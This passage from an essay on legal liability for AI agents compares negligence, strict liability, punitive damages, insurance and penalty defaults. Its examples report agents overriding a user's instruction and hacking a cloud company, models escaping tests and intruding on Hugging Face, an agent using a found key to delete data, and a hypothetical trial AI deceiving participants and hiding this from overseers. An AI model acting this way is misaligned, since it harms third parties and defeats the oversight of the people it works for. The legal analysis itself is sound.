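- The firm that supplied the browser tool could say that the tool worked perfectly, though it might have blocked a website it knew to be harmful.
- Y should have tested the assistant and given Alice a way to supervise it. It could also rely on the warning in its terms.
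- Alice had to behave like a reasonable non-technical user. She had written in her own safeguard, and could hardly have watched the assistant all night.
- Z had industry-standard security. The group wondered whether such companies should start guarding against agents in particular.

The reasoning log helps Alice on causation, because if the assistant read her instruction and overrode it, a better-worded one would probably have made no difference. But the log is no more reliable on motives than the PocketOS agent's confession was. The last obstacle is remoteness. The group thought that hacking a cloud company was arguably an abnormal escalation from running errands. One view, which matched Herbosch's, was that only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, so a company that deploys a trading agent can foresee that the agent will lose people money, even if it does not expect the agent to steal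 from their accounts. The group could not say how broadly a court should describe the type of harm in Alice's case, and accepted that everyone might have taken reasonable care.

Strict liability spares victims all of this. In the version the group discussed, they could sue any of a defined set of companies, such as the model's developer, Y and whoever deployed the agent. The companies would then divide the damages according to how much control each had. Because that could take years of technical argument, one company might have to pay first and recover from the others later. The group found it hard to decide which companies should be in the set and which should pay first.

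Members disagreed about whether this would be wise. Some feared that liability would be open-ended, because an agent's harm can spread much further than an explosion's, and thought companies might stay out of the market. Others worried that users would become careless, and that a company that spent heavily on safety would be no better off than one that did not.

That last worry is mostly mistaken, at least where courts measure damages accurately, because a careful developer still pays out less often than a careless one under strict liability. Careful companies do lose the chance to prove in public that they did nothing wrong, which may matter to their reputation. The worry about users is better founded, but a court can reduce the award to a careless user, as courts already do in negligence cases.

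The group's compromises included limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, or to victims within one or two steps of the agent. Under the last limit, Z might recover, but the people whose documents leaked might not.

### Judging what the agent did

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two other Yale law professors, argue that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using AI agents, which have no intentions in the human sense. They argue that the law should therefore apply objective standards, as it often does to people. For example, it can presume that someone intends the foreseeable consequences of their actions. The people and companies behind the agent would be responsible for its failures.

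Who bears the loss depends largely on whose conduct the court measures. If the agent's conduct has to be reasonable, the freight company or the developer pays for the deletion however careful it was, because no reasonable clerk would use a stranger's key. If only the company's conduct has to be reasonable, this is ordinary negligence, and the engineering firm still bears the 0.5%. Ayres and Balkin mostly favour reasonable care by designers and users, which points to the second reading.

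The first reading closes the gap, but Ramakrishnan shows that it is often unclear what a reasonable agent would do. If nearly every doctor uses the same diagnostic model, its error rate becomes the profession's error rate, so the model can never count as negligent. If a household assistant burns the house down, there is no human profession to compare it with. These problems largely disappear when the agent does something that would be a crime no matter who did it.

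Ramakrishnan builds on those cases and would change negligence law in two places, the first being the duty of care. Developers would owe a duty to guard against releasing agents that act in ways that would be crimes or deliberate torts if a human did them, and the duty would extend to purely financial loss. In Ramakrishnan's comparison, the law treats someone defrauded by a careless developer's agent the same as someone who buys shares on the advice of a stock trader's escaped parrot, and almost everybody would think that wrong.

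There is some precedent. In 2023 New York's highest court let a negligence claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank allegedly had reason to know that the employee was a risk. An AI developer is closer to its agent than the bank was to its employee, since it made the agent. Many developers have also promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, which closely resembles the Hugging Face intrusion, a model keeps entering somebody's database and damages nothing, but the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat. American tort law currently offers the owner little recourse, so a court would have to take the content of the new duty from the hacking statute.

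The second change concerns proof. In an American civil trial, the judge normally ends the case if the claimant has no evidence that the defendant was careless. An old exception covers accidents that ordinarily happen only through carelessness, such as a barrel of flour falling out of a warehouse window. Ramakrishnan would extend it to AI, so that if a model clearly malfunctioned, the jury could find against the developer on that fact alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care.

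A malfunction could mean behaviour that breaks a clear safety expectation, or behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it. The second definition draws on O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers should build agents to obey the law when the stakes are high, as in government work. Under either definition, victims would depend less on expert witnesses, who are scarce because many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them.

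This inference becomes less fair as more developers take care. Suppose half of them install the safeguard, and agents without it cause four times as many deletions. Careless developers then account for 80% of deletions, and the jury will usually be right. If nine in ten developers install it, the careless share falls to about 31%. Juries that kept finding for victims would then mostly be holding careful developers liable, and negligence would have become strict liability without anyone deciding that it should. If juries instead believed the careful developers, victims would bear the residual loss.

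### Tigers, dogs and dynamite

Others would apply the common law's existing strict liability rules. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The usual explanation for these rules, according to *Just Strict Liability*, is that some activities are extraordinarily dangerous even when they are reasonable enough not to count as negligent, so whoever undertakes them should pay for the harm. The article criticises this explanation because it lets judges treat any activity they favour as ordinary, which in effect subsidises it.

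American courts commonly apply this rule only to an activity that carries a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that is not in common use. Training the most powerful models is uncommon, if only because few companies can afford the computing power, but businesses already commonly use agents. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things, such as gun makers, as opposed to the people who use them. The rule would therefore almost certainly not cover the freight company's file-clearing agent.

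A developer that removes its own models' safeguards to test how well they can hack is a much better fit. Few companies do this, the developer carries out the activity itself, and the events of 2026 suggest that the danger persists even when a company tries to contain it. Ramakrishnan's objection that the public benefits from access to the model is weaker here because the public has no access, though the tests do produce knowledge about safety.

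*Rylands v Fletcher* would be of limited help in England, because the courts there confine it to damage to land. Singapore's courts have extended it to welding and similar work that can start fires, so the analogy to AI agents could be taken further there.

The law on animals draws a finer distinction. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable from the start, but the owner of a dog is usually strictly liable only after learning that this particular dog is dangerous. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2026), a scholar who had commented on Anthropic's written principles for Claude similarly distinguished between domestic and wild agents, and said the aim should be domestic agents that follow the law. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, mention the rule about dogs but point out that AI systems, unlike animals, can reason in sophisticated ways. That difference does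 not obviously help the developer, because an agent that can work out how to get around safeguards needs stronger ones.

Mukherjee and Chang think it is often impossible to separate what the human contributed from what the AI did. Instead of using analogies or searching for a cause, they would adopt strict-liability or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or particular industries, which would require legislation. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

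### The party best able to prevent the harm

Under strict liability, the law still has to settle who is liable. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has proposed allocating liability for AI agents according to each party's ability to prevent the harm. An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further and would put the whole loss on the party most able to prevent it. It identifies that party as the deployer, and would treat the AI's actions as the deployer's own.

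This works well for the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer. In the freight example, the two tests point to different companies. The freight company deployed the agent, but only the developer could build the permission check. If the freight company could get the same protection by restricting the agent's keys for $5,000, it would be the better company to bear the loss. A judge would need good information about both options to choose correctly.

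Putting the loss on the wrong company would matter less than it seems, because the two companies can shift the cost between themselves by contract if both understand the risk and can pay. The engineering firm mainly cares that one of them owes it the money.

Ability to prevent harm also does little to settle who should bear the last $20,000, which by definition nobody could have prevented at a sensible cost. IMDA's group suggested looking at who benefits from the agent. On that test, the engineering firm should be the last to bear the loss, because it gained nothing from the freight company's tidier storage.

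### When the unexpected has happened before

Defenders of existing law also reply that unforeseeable behaviour is becoming rare. Some members of the Singapore group argued that everyone now knows agents act in unexpected ways, so companies that build or deploy them have foreseen that risk and accepted it. Others answered that foreseeing "something unexpected" is too vague, because courts need a defined type of harm.

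Published incidents establish which kinds of harm are foreseeable, as the Hugging Face intrusion did for escapes from tests and PocketOS did for agents that use a key they find. California's AI safety law and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish how they guard against models that, without meaningful human oversight, carry out cyberattacks or commit what would be theft or extortion if a human did it. A company that has published such a plan can hardly tell a judge that the event was unimaginable. In the animal cases, a dog's earlier bite puts its owner on notice, and OpenAI had comparable notice by the time it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

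This reply closes much of the gap. Once the type of harm is foreseeable, the developer can no longer rely on remoteness, and a claimant can more easily argue that the developer owed a duty of care. Developers also learn from each incident which safeguards to build, so leaving one out looks more careless than it did a year earlier.

But foreseeing a harm is different from being careless about it. The developer in the freight example knows the remaining risk exactly, and a court applying Learned Hand's test would still find in its favour.

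## The case for defaults that punish

A court applying Learned Hand's test leaves the engineering firm with the residual loss, and a developer that took much less care may also avoid paying if its victims never sue. People who want harsher default rules have proposed three. Strict liability makes companies pay for all the harm their agents do, so that the price of an agent includes the cost of its accidents. Punitive damages, as economists would use them, make up for harm that nobody traces to the company or that is too large for it to pay for. A penalty default is meant to draw out information. Lawmakers choose a rule that the better-informed party dislikes and let that party avoid it by revealing what it knows.

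### When most victims recover nothing

The earlier comparison of strict liability with negligence assumed that every victim sues and can prove its case. On that assumption, the developer's $40,000 safeguard saves it $60,000 in expected damages per customer. If only one victim in four succeeds, expected damages are $20,000 without the safeguard and $5,000 with it, so the safeguard saves only $15,000 and the developer skips it.

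Even under strict liability, many victims will never learn that an agent caused the harm, won't know whose agent it was, or will find the claim too small to pursue, so one in four may be too high an estimate.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, recommend correcting for this with punitive damages when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay. In the engineering firm's case, the total is $16 million, of which $12 million is punitive, and the safeguard is again worth $60,000 to the developer.

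On this theory it doesn't matter how outrageous the conduct was. A careless developer that told every victim at once should pay no punitive damages, because it had no chance of escaping liability. American courts, however, normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Both approaches supported punitive damages in *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), in which a motel had knowingly rented out rooms with bedbugs. A jury gave each of two guests $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld this, partly because such small injuries seldom lead to lawsuits and the motel would otherwise have profited from its silence.

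That ratio of 37 to 1 is unusual. The US Supreme Court said in the same year that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The engineering firm's 3 to 1 would pass, but if only one victim in twenty succeeded, the ratio under the multiplier would have to be 19 to 1. English judges award punitive damages in very few situations, such as when the defendant calculated that the wrong would earn more than it cost. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce an American punitive award in 1992, reasoning that punishment is a matter for the criminal law.

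A jury also has to estimate how often the defendant escapes liability, which is hard because unreported harm usually leaves no record. AI developers are an exception because their logs can record harm that victims never report. If a search of a developer's logs found 80 intrusions and victims had reported 20, damages would be multiplied by four. But quadrupling awards also makes hiding an intrusion four times as valuable, and a developer can avoid the calculation by keeping worse logs.

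### Weil's proposal for risks too large to insure

Multiplying awards doesn't help with a disaster like Ramakrishnan's trillion-dollar accident, which would ruin the developer whatever the award. Weil makes the same point in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes like these, where compensation would not be feasible.

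Weil would therefore charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, when the same system causes a smaller harm that a court can deal with. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people instead of telling its human overseers. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe to release, and it was lucky that the flaws came to light without a catastrophe.

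The punitive damages for one plaintiff, S, would be:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm for which no court could make the company pay. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm the company's conduct was expected to cause, so CP ÷ CT is the plaintiff's share of that harm. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that would halve the chance of the injury would also halve the chance of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they would cut the chance of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of the same measure across all compensable harm.

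Weil supposes that the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Valuing each of eight billion lives at $10 million and leaving out future generations gives an expected loss, N, of $80 billion. Suppose the trial caused $100 million of compensable harm, $1 million of it to one patient. If that patient's injuries were as closely tied to the catastrophic risk as the average injury, the patient would receive 1% of N, or $800 million, in punitive damages.

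The formula gives companies a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A company that made its system less likely to hurt trial patients, but no less likely to cause a catastrophe, would pay less compensation but the same punitive damages. The weighting also separates accidents by how much evidence they provide about the danger of losing control of AI. An agent's escape from a test provides some, while a flight booked by an agent for the wrong month provides very little.

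American courts could hardly adopt Weil's formula by themselves. It makes the patient's award 800 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has objected to huge awards, partly because defendants had no fair notice of them. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also forbade juries to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and the formula charges for a risk to everyone alive. A statute might fare better because it would give defendants notice.

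The estimate of N is another weakness. Weil would have experts test whether a model could cause particular catastrophes and how likely it would be to try. Juries would then choose a figure from the range a reasonable person could have held when the company trained or released the system, ignoring that an accident followed. That range might be very wide. If one expert put the chance of extinction at one in ten million and another at one in a hundred thousand, N would be $8 billion by the first estimate and $800 billion by the second.

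Weil also concedes, in the discussion below *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that companies might work hard to eliminate warning shots, the small accidents that reveal a danger, without doing much to prevent the catastrophe itself. The weighting reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the formula never applies to a company whose system hurts nobody before the catastrophe. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works badly for catastrophic risks that are unlikely to give any warning.

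Punishing a near miss also requires a victim who sues. The Hugging Face intrusion is close to Weil's idea of a near miss, because it did limited damage and came from a developer losing control of its models, but as of September 2026 Hugging Face had not sued. Each plaintiff collects only a proportionate share of N, so if victims with a quarter of the harm sue, the company pays for a quarter of the risk. Courts would also have to apply the detection multiplier.

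Despite these problems, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. This argument is strong where companies can pay and victims can find them.

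### Defendants who can't pay and defendants nobody can find

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models how much care people and companies take when they are judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay in full. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets builds the file-clearing agent, and the freight company is its only customer. If the agent deletes the engineering firm's $4 million of records, the start-up loses its $1 million and closes. It has nothing more to lose, so a larger award makes no difference to it. These are its incentives under strict liability, beside those of a developer that can pay:

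| Developer's situation | Expected payment without the safeguard | Expected payment with it | What the $40,000 safeguard saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays every victim in full | $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Pays one victim in four | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Pays one in four, awards quadrupled | $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Has only $1 million | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Has only $1 million, awards quadrupled | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

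The second and fourth rows are identical, but a court can restore the incentive by raising the award only in the second. For this reason, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan complain in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists had used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms. They would distinguish a defendant who can't pay from one who isn't caught.

Under strict liability, the safeguard is worth buying only for a developer with at least about $2.7 million, because it cuts the chance of losing everything by 1.5 percentage points. Under negligence, $2 million is enough, because a developer that installs the safeguard owes nothing after an accident. So for a developer with $2.3 million, strict liability produces less safety than negligence, even though it is the harsher rule. In Shavell's model, negligence likewise preserves the incentive to take care at lower levels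 of wealth.

The two problems also make each other worse. If only one victim in four succeeds and the court quadruples the award, the developer must have about $10.7 million to lose before the safeguard is worthwhile.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can then run a copy. The developer can't switch the copies off, correct them or read their logs, and users can remove the safeguards with a little further training. A developer that gives its weights away also can't cover expected damages by raising its price, as one that sells access to an agent can. A victim could sue the user, who may be a student unable to pay. If the developer is a foreign company with no assets in the victim's country, a judgment against it may be worth very little.

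Some agents will have no traceable owner. Someone could rent a server under a false name, install an open-weight model, give it a broad goal and stop monitoring it. If victims traced such people once in a hundred times, the engineering firm's award would have to be $400 million, and the person who owed it probably couldn't pay even the original $4 million.

### What insurance can add

Insurance puts a solvent company behind a defendant that can't pay, and gives that company a reason to check how careful the defendant is. In 2026, though, insurers were still working out how much AI risk they had already taken on. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports an estimate that more than 90% of their exposure to AI comes from "silent" cover, meaning older policies whose wording neither includes nor excludes AI. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals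 said clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

A policy that doesn't mention AI may well pay the engineering firm, but it does nothing for safety, because the insurer never priced the agent or asked about safeguards. Some insurers have responded by excluding the risk. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general business policies from January 2026. Others sell cover designed for AI. Armilla, for example, offers policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

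Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University who advises the insurer Relm, told Douglas that insurers are more likely to absorb AI into ordinary policies than to exclude it widely. Lior thinks they may not fix the policy wording until one very large loss forces them to. In that case, cover could become scarce just when victims and companies most want it.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, since it would be paying to protect assets it doesn't have. Compulsory insurance would not leave that choice to each developer. By February 2026, Weil's framework combined strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk by Weil (Harvard College, 2026). Britain already links insurance to strict liability for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer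 compensates the victim of a crash that happens while the car is driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory cover makes companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if they can't. For example, an insurer that can check for the safeguard would charge the start-up about $20,000 a year with it and $80,000 without it, leaving aside the insurer's own costs and profit. The safeguard would cut the premium by $60,000, so the start-up would buy it. An insurer that can't check has to charge everyone the same, so the safeguard wouldn't lower the start-up's premium.

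Insurance can be worse than none when the insurer can't check whether the developer has installed a safeguard. An uninsured developer with $3 million would install the safeguard because doing so saves it $45,000. If the law made that developer buy full cover from an insurer that couldn't check, the developer would no longer install it.

Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay. Shavell objects that this keeps out small companies whose products are worth the risk. An agent worth $90,000 to the freight company would justify the $60,000 cost of the safeguard and the remaining harm, but a rule requiring $4 million in assets would keep the start-up from selling it, even though the start-up could afford the $20,000 premium.

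Insurers can assess how careful a customer is and reward care. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo that supports compulsory cover despite its title, lists three ways to do this: charge a deductible, adjust premiums to the customer's record, and write inspections and safety practices into the policy. For AI, the memo predicts that insurers will begin with crude categories. Two leading developers might pay the same premium although only one tests its models rigorously, so the careful developer would subsidise the careless one. Models also change faster than annual policies are renewed.

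Correlated losses are harder to insure. An insurer can cope with a thousand customers who each run a 0.5% risk of a $4 million deletion, because it can expect about five deletions and $20 million in claims. If all thousand use the same model and one faulty update makes a tenth of their agents delete files in the same week, the claims come to $400 million. The memo's precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when the security firm's update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the insured losses at up to $1.5 billion.

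Compulsory insurance would also need a way to deal with people who don't buy it. British motorists must carry insurance, and insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI could pay the engineering firm even if nobody identified the agent's owner. But the fund would not make that owner more careful, and responsible companies would pay for the uninsured ones.

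Insurance also fits awkwardly with Weil's punitive damages. California's Supreme Court held in 1999 that a company can't pass punitive damages on to its insurer, because that would defeat the punishment. Weil's awards are meant to put a price on risk, but unless California made an exception for them, a start-up would again face bills it couldn't pay.

### Dividing liability between developer and operator

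Two solvent companies can shift a loss between themselves by contract, but economists have found that the law's choice of who is liable still matters when one company can't see how careful the other has been.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an operator who uses an AI system to help decide whether to do something profitable that might hurt strangers, such as building to a new design. The system recommends for or against. Sometimes it is unreliable, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The developer can spend money to make this happen less often, but its customers can't see how much it spends. The operator can pay to check a recommendation, which catches some of the bad ones.

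If the operator pays for the harm, it makes the right decisions about when to check and when to go ahead. But the developer then has no reason to improve the system, because it owes no damages and customers can't see the improvement. If the developer pays, it invests in accuracy, but the operator checks too little. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the operator should be liable only when getting people to check is critical, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough that checking isn't worthwhile.

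In the model, making the developer liable can lead people to use AI less, because an operator who expects to check carelessly worries about the damage to their own reputation. Better technology can do harm by leading people to stop making checks that were still worthwhile. When people become better at checking, the developer may invest less in accuracy.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable unless the operator failed to supervise. This rule leaves few cases in which operator liability is better, but it requires courts to be able to determine whether the operator supervised.

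The operator in this model reads a recommendation before acting on it, but an AI agent may leave no time for that, as PocketOS found. This favours making the developer liable. However, the deployer's most useful precautions come before the agent starts, and the freight company could restrict its agent's keys for $5,000 whatever the developer did. For agents, the conditional rule makes the most sense if the deployer's duty is to limit access in advance, because a court can check that more easily than whether the deployer was paying attention.

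Hay and Spier (2005), on whose work De Chiara and colleagues build, show that users alone should be liable if they have enough money and can see how much the manufacturer spends on safety. When users are too poor, making the manufacturer pay the shortfall may be better. Under that rule, if the freight company had only $1 million, the developer would owe the engineering firm the other $3 million, and so would have a reason to be careful about its customers.

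The best rule may also change over time. Lior supports strict liability now, while nobody knows how to make AI reliably safe. Lior expects a shift to negligence once the industry has developed safety measures comparable to seat belts and airbags, because courts will then have a standard to judge companies by.

### Rules that make companies reveal what they know

Deciding who should bear the loss depends on information that developers hold, such as how often their agents use keys they weren't given. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed penalty defaults for such problems in 1989. Before then, most scholars thought that a default rule in contract law should be whatever most parties would have chosen. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a rule that one party doesn't want, so that it has to disclose what it knows to get a different one.

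A well-known example of a default that punishes is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill in Gloucester stood idle because its crankshaft had broken, and a carrier was late delivering the broken shaft to the makers, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier couldn't have known that the mill had stopped. Under that rule, a miller who wants to be able to recover large losses has to tell the carrier about them in advance. The carrier can then charge more and hurry.

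With AI agents, the developer has the information, so the default would penalize the developer instead. In the earlier example, the freight company underestimated the chance that its agent would delete its booking database, so it would bear that risk for only $300 a year off the price. If the developer revealed the true chance, the company would want $800 off, to pay for a backup and cover the remaining risk, so the developer doesn't reveal it.

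Suppose the developer owed the whole $300,000 cost of a deletion by default, and could pass the loss to the company only by stating the measured risk in the contract. Staying silent would then cost the developer $2,000 a year, the price of the safeguard, while disclosing the risk would still cost it $800. So it would disclose the risk, and the company would buy the backup.

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that contract law contains no penalty defaults and that the supposed examples have better explanations. On this view, *Hadley* gives carriers and customers the terms most of them would want. The Florida State University Law Review published his article in 2006 with Ayres's reply, "Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults". One of Ayres and Gertner's original examples holds up fairly well. If an American sales contract leaves out the price, a court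 fills in a reasonable one, but if it leaves out the quantity, the court normally refuses to enforce it. Hardly anyone wants that result, so people write the quantity down.

In the same issue, Maskin asked in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules* whether economic theory justifies such rules at all, and Ayres took Maskin's answer to be no. For AI, Posner's objection matters mainly to those who hope judges will create a penalty default on their own, since a legislature can write one deliberately. Judges seem unlikely to try. Douglas describes a July 2026 study of 559 US federal opinions involving AI, which found that courts relied mainly on existing doctrine.

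Penalty defaults may also fail to bring the information out. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, points out that the theory assumes the losses from a broken contract are certain. They actually depend on chance, so a party may prefer to stay silent and risk the penalty. The developer might do so if disclosing one deletion rate would scare away its other customers. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, adds that companies using standard forms barely mind a penalty that hits their competitors equally and that customers end up paying for, a description that closely fits AI vendors' terms.

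A contract rule also doesn't protect strangers, who never see the contract. Environmental law addresses this problem with what Bradley Karkkainen called "regulatory penalty defaults", harsh rules that apply unless a company makes satisfactory arrangements of its own. The US Endangered Species Act, for example, forbids landowners to harm a protected species, but allows some harm by those who submit a plan stating the likely damage and how they will limit it.

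Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation*, propose penalty defaults for AI so that companies disclose and reduce harms before they happen. In the freight example, such a rule could make the developer strictly liable to strangers unless it had told a regulator how often its agents use keys they find and had installed safeguards to prevent this. A developer that complied would be liable only for negligence. Strict liability costs a careful developer $20,000 more per customer than negligence, so it would go to considerable trouble to comply. The engineering firm would give up its claim when a compliant developer's agent deleted its records, in exchange for a lower chance of losing them.

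No legislature appears to have adopted the proposal for AI, though some rules come close. Under the revised European directive, courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence, which penalises silence once a lawsuit has begun. California and New York require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, but neither state makes liability depend on doing so. A more recent paper, *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), warns that AI safety penalties can select for concealed misbehaviour.

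That problem especially weakens a penalty default, which deters a company only if victims would find out anyway. If one in four does, strict liability costs the careful developer $5,000 per customer instead of $20,000, and staying silent becomes much more attractive. The penalty would barely affect the start-up with $1 million.

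## The case for limiting liability, and how earlier industries obtained limits

Harsher default rules also keep some useful agents off the market. In the freight example, strict liability added $20,000 to the price of an agent that was worth $50,000 to the company, and the company stopped using it. Supporters of liability limits think the lost benefits of such agents would outweigh the extra safety.

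Dean Ball, a policy writer, argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that innovative American industries have very often had limited exposure to lawsuits, and gives Covid vaccines, rocket launches, cell towers and social media as examples. He published the piece in Hyperdimensional shortly before he became an AI adviser to the Trump White House in 2025. Software vendors have had much the same protection because their contracts disclaim liability and victims struggle to prove that code caused a physical injury. Ball doubts that such protection can last for AI. Judges built strict product liability in the twentieth century largely without legislatures, and they could extend it to AI in the same way.

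### Misuse, shared benefits and small firms

The most familiar argument for limits is that the maker of a general-purpose tool can't foresee everything people will do with it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes this argument in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it would gain from lower liability. It predicts that developers who had to pay for their users' misconduct would protect themselves by refusing whole subjects or giving vaguer answers, which would make their products worse for honest users. It proposes that courts presume the user is liable for whatever the user prompted. A victim could overcome this presumption if the developer was clearly responsible, for instance because it had designed the product to do wrong.

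This argument is strong for a person who uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email and much weaker for an agent that departs from its instructions. In the Singapore group's example, Alice told her assistant to ask before doing anything sensitive, but it hacked into a cloud company while she slept. The presumption would initially put the blame on Alice, and the victims would have trouble overcoming it because nobody designed the assistant to hack.

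Another argument for limits is Ramakrishnan's point that some benefits reach people who never pay for them. For example, vaccinating a child also protects others. Suppose a vaccine maker earns $1 on each dose, rare injuries cost victims an average of $2 per dose, and each dose saves other people $10. If the maker has to pay for the injuries, it loses $1 a dose and stops production, although society would be $9 a dose better off with the vaccine. The maker could charge more, but then some parents would skip the vaccine. The same argument applies to developers who give their models away and so earn nothing from most of the good the models do.

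The third argument concerns competition. Suppose defending a lawsuit costs $500,000, even when the developer wins. A developer with a hundred customers can recover that by charging each $5,000 more, but a developer with ten customers would need $50,000 from each, which is all the agent is worth to the freight company. a16z warns that the result could be a "liability cartel" of a few firms rich enough to survive in court.

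That argument is stronger for legal fees than for damages. A start-up with $1 million can't lose more than $1 million, so bankruptcy already caps its liability. Faster dismissal of weak claims would therefore solve much of the problem with little harm to victims. The firm also wants limits that would harm victims more. It suggests letting public officials, instead of private litigants, bring claims over AI development, but the attorneys general who have sued so far aren't seeking damages for companies like Hugging Face.

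It would also make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If a court blamed the freight company and the developer equally for the $4 million deletion, and the freight company had only $1 million, the engineering firm would collect $3 million. Under the traditional rule, which some states still follow, the firm could collect the remaining $1 million from the developer.

### Safe harbours

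Some supporters of limits would attach conditions to them. In Hyperdimensional, Ball considers two compromises. Developers could get immunity or a firm limit on damages in exchange for accepting a regulator like the one that approves drugs. Or an industry body could set standards, with a safe harbour for companies that met them. A start-up with a better idea could instead ignore the standards and rely on its insurance.

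Ball's own, more experimental idea is to have AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The contract would price the risk and perhaps provide for third parties, and developers would get a shield against tort claims in return. A reader commented on the essay that the hard question is what a careless developer owes someone it has no contract with. Ball answered that the contract could include compensation for third parties, but unless lawmakers require this, it depends on two companies choosing to protect them. Ball also doesn't think contracts can handle catastrophes, for which he suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

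*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examines two bills that offer such exchanges. California's SB 813 would let the attorney general license private bodies to audit AI developers. A developer that passed would have a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers from liability for errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. The professionals would be responsible for the results. To keep this protection, a developer would have to publish its system's uses, limitations and known failures, and avoid recklessness and fraud. The bill has not become law.

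Haykel thinks that private auditors might compete for customers by being lenient, and that an audit could be out of date within weeks. The riskiest developers could choose not to apply. It is also unclear whether anyone knows enough to certify an agent. In February 2025 Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without asking, even though OpenAI had built in safeguards against unauthorised purchases.

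If auditors were as demanding as a court, a safe harbour would change little for the freight developer, which already wins a negligence case once it has installed the $40,000 safeguard. The safe harbour would matter if auditors overlooked a precaution such as the $8,000 staff review, because a developer that carelessly skipped the review would then have a defence it lacks under ordinary negligence law. The main benefit to developers is knowing before an accident what counts as enough care.

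Supporters of limits disagree about whether companies should have to accept audits and compulsory disclosure in return. a16z thinks large companies can bear these requirements but start-ups can't, so it would limit liability without them.

### Nuclear power

Congress first let private companies own nuclear reactors in 1954, and ordinary state tort law applied. A court might well have ruled a reactor abnormally dangerous and made its operator pay for an accident without proof of carelessness. In 1957 a government study estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would provide only $60 million of cover. Utilities and reactor makers told Congress that they would not risk their companies on those terms.

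The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy as much insurance as was available. It added $500 million of government cover and capped everyone's combined liability for an accident at $560 million. The cover includes suppliers as well as the operator, so victims can be paid whichever company was at fault.

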